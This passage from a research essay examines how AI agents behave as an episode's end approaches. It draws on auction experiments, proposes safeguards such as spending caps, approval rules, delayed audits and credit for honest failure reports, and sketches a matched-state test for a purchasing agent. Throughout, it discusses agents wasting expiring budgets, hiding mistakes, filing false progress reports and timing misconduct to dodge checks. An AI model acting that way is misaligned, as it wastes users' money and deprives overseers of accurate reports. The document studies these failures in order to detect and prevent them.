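*Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2006) tested random closings on 216 students. One type of auction always had six rounds of bidding. Another ended after the fifth or sixth round with equal probability. In the third, called a candle auction, the chance of ending was 5% after the first round and rose by 5 percentage points per round, with a maximum of 20 rounds. At those odds, about 7% of candle auctions would reach a tenth round.

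Experienced bidders with a fixed close typically opened below 20% of what the item was worth to them and made their serious bid in round 6. When the auction could end after round 5, they made that bid in round 5. In the candle auction, they typically bid the full value in round 1. People thus treated a round as the last as soon as it might be. Neither revenue nor efficiency differed significantly between the rules. However, a later experiment, *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values*, found that sellers did better with a candle auction when the item was worth the same to every bidder.

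Another option is to tell the agent when the episode ends but not when it will be scored. *Overview of Polkadot and its Design Considerations* (2020) describes blockchain auctions in which bidders have a fixed window of several hours and the system determines the closing moment afterwards. A developer could similarly score an agent's accounts at a randomly chosen step, which would make it pointless to tidy them up only at the end. But the last steps would rarely count, so the agent would have little reason to do useful work in them.

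### What hiding the end costs

Agents that can't see the time left plan worse when timing matters. In Pardo and colleagues' grid, for example, such an agent set off towards goals it could not reach in time. *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023) found that, in simulated blockchain auctions, an uncertain closing time could significantly hurt last-minute bidders because they might fail to bid. An AI agent that leaves its report or backup until last also risks never producing it. Cognition's change to the apparent context limit created a similar need to save work early.

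Hiding a fixed limit is also different from making it random. Pardo and colleagues explain that an agent that can't see the clock experiences the limit as a random ending, with a probability that seems to depend on the agent's own behaviour. If it stays in its starting position for a 100-step episode, it sees the episode end there once in 100 steps, but if it always moves away immediately, it never does. It may therefore learn to avoid or prefer places merely because of when it tends to visit them.

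The agent may work out a hidden limit from experience. In Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past*, teams played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length or the chance of continuing. After playing against earlier partners, they apparently began to treat the game as having a definite end. A language model could do the same from records of previous runs, or guess from its training that such games usually have ten rounds.

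Misconduct may also move instead of disappearing. Bagunu's eavesdropping agents shifted to earlier blocks when episode lengths were random. At the middle noise level, detection rates for the three algorithms fell from 29.8% to 28.8%, from 39.8% to 38.9% and from 67.3% to 55.4%. Bagunu recommends randomisation but considers it insufficient on its own. Tests of a random ending should therefore count misconduct over the whole run, not just in the last steps.

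### Safeguards that limit the damage

Some safeguards restrict what an agent can do near the end, whatever its incentives. Suppose the company that gave its purchasing agent $1,000 also caps spending at $100 an hour. If the agent has $300 left at 11 p.m., it can waste at most $100 before midnight. But an agent that plans ahead would start at 9 p.m. and waste all $300. The cap gives someone time to notice the waste, but it also blocks a useful $300 purchase.

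For permitted harm, a fixed limit per step has a clearer advantage. If a car may cause 10 units of harm in 100 steps, a limit of 0.1 per step prevents it from saving the whole allowance for the last step. Tomashevskiy's filter divides the remaining allowance by the steps left, so a car that has caused no harm before the last step may cause all 10 units then. But a fixed limit also forbids a single risky manoeuvre that would prevent greater harm later.

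A company could also require human approval for irreversible actions late in a run. If the rule covers only the last ten steps, the agent can act just before the rule takes effect. Requiring approval for the same types of action throughout the run avoids this, but takes more of the reviewers' time. Many requests may still arrive just before the deadline and overload reviewers, as happens to contracting officials in September.

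A company could spread the reviews out by adapting a rule from the US government's auctions of radio spectrum. Roth and Ockenfels note that these auctions had activity rules, which prevented bidders from joining only near the end. Similarly, the company could allow a large purchase in the last hour only if the agent had proposed it earlier in the day. Reviewers would then have time to consider it, and urgent purchases could go through a separate approval process.

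Checks after the episode work differently, because they change the agent's incentives by making later discoveries count. If cheating gains $g$ points and an audit detects it with probability $q$, the penalty $F$ has to satisfy

$$qF > g$$

If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty must exceed 8 points to deter the supplier's agent on its last order, just as an immediate fine must. The audit can come a week later, provided the developer keeps records that the agent can't alter and waits for the audit's result before using the score in training. For a language model that is no longer being trained, the penalty is only a statement in the prompt, and the model may ignore or disbelieve it.

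An accepted way to report unfinished work gives an agent in a shortage an alternative to lying. Let a completed task earn 1, an honest report of failure earn $u$, and a false report of success earn 1 if nobody detects it and 0 otherwise. Honesty then pays more when

$$u > 1-q$$

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the honest report has to earn more than 0.75, so finishing the task adds less than 0.25. If tasks take effort or money, the agent may then give up too easily. Raising the chance of detection to 90% lowers the necessary credit to just over 0.1, so credit for honest reports works best alongside good checks.

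Researchers have tested few of these safeguards. Tomashevskiy tested per-step limits in a driving simulator, but not fixed ones. Anthropic tested an instruction not to make false progress reports, but did not vary how much time the agent had left. Nobody seems to have tested whether late approvals, delayed audits or credit for unfinished work reduce distortions near the end of an episode.

### A test with matched states

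Testers can't isolate the effect of an approaching end using records of ordinary runs, because by then the agent has usually also spent money, filled its context window and made mistakes. Instead, they can save an agent's state partway through a run and restart it several times, changing only the stated number of remaining steps, for example from 40 to 2. The conversation, the money and the current offers stay the same.

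The purchasing agent would need two saved states. In the surplus state, it has finished its list with $300 left, and new requests may still arrive. A supplier offers it the pallet of paper. In the shortage state, it has $40 left and needs a $90 toner cartridge. A seller offers an unbranded one for $40 that may not fit the printer, and the agent is told that no other cartridge will be available that day. Two steps are enough to buy something and report in either state, so the agent is never short of time.

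The tester would run each state with a near and a distant end, and with the end visible or hidden, which makes eight conditions. When the end is hidden, the model gets exactly the same input at the first decision whether the end is near or distant. Any difference in that decision comes from chance or a fault in the set-up, so these runs help check the set-up.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. First, the surplus runs with a visible end should include a version in which unspent money carries over to the next day. If a near end increases poor purchases only when the money expires, expiry is the likely cause. Second, every saved state should include an earlier duplicate order that the user will notice about ten steps after that state. If only two steps remain, the user will notice it after the episode ends, so the tester can see whether the agent is less likely to admit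 the mistake when no penalty can follow.

The main measures would be:

- how much the agent spends on things worth less than their price
- whether it buys the unbranded cartridge, and whether it warns the user that it may not fit
- whether it reports or cancels the duplicate order
- any difference between its final report and the record of its actions
- how many checks it skips, and whether it leaves usable notes

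The table shows what each explanation predicts for these measures.

| Explanation | Surplus | Shortage | Hidden end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money is about to expire | More poor purchases near a visible end, unless money carries over | Little effect of time left | No effect of time left |
| The money is too short | No cut corners | Cut corners with a near or distant end | Same as with a visible end |
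| Later penalties no longer count | Mistake hidden more often near a visible end | Mistake hidden more often near a visible end | No effect of time left |
| The agent cheats regardless of time | Same rate with a near or distant end | Same rate with a near or distant end | Same rate as with a visible end |
| The agent guesses that the end is near | Not tested by a visible end | Not tested by a visible end | Behaviour resembles a visible near end |

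More than one explanation can be true, so the tester should report each measure separately instead of combining them into a single misconduct score. To also test gambling, the tester could add a bonus for completing the list and let cheaper cartridges appear at random. Waiting for one would then be worthwhile with 40 steps left but not with two.

The tester would need about 200 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in poor purchases from 10% of runs when the end is distant to 20% when it is near. One run per condition, as in several of the game experiments, would reveal only very large effects. Some offers should also have intermediate value, so that the tester can detect changes in the agent's threshold for accepting them.

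The tester should save every prompt exactly as the model received it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, the mistaken comparison with backward induction accompanied a description of the games as having a randomly drawn length and a known maximum, but the actual prompts gave only the current round number.

A finding of no effect can also have several explanations. Affonso found that some models that kept cooperating in the last round mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, but could not rule out that they hadn't applied backward induction. After each run, the tester could ask the model how many steps had been left and what would happen to the unspent money. A model that answers correctly and still refuses the paper may care about the user's money, while one that answers incorrectly may behave differently once it understands the deadline.
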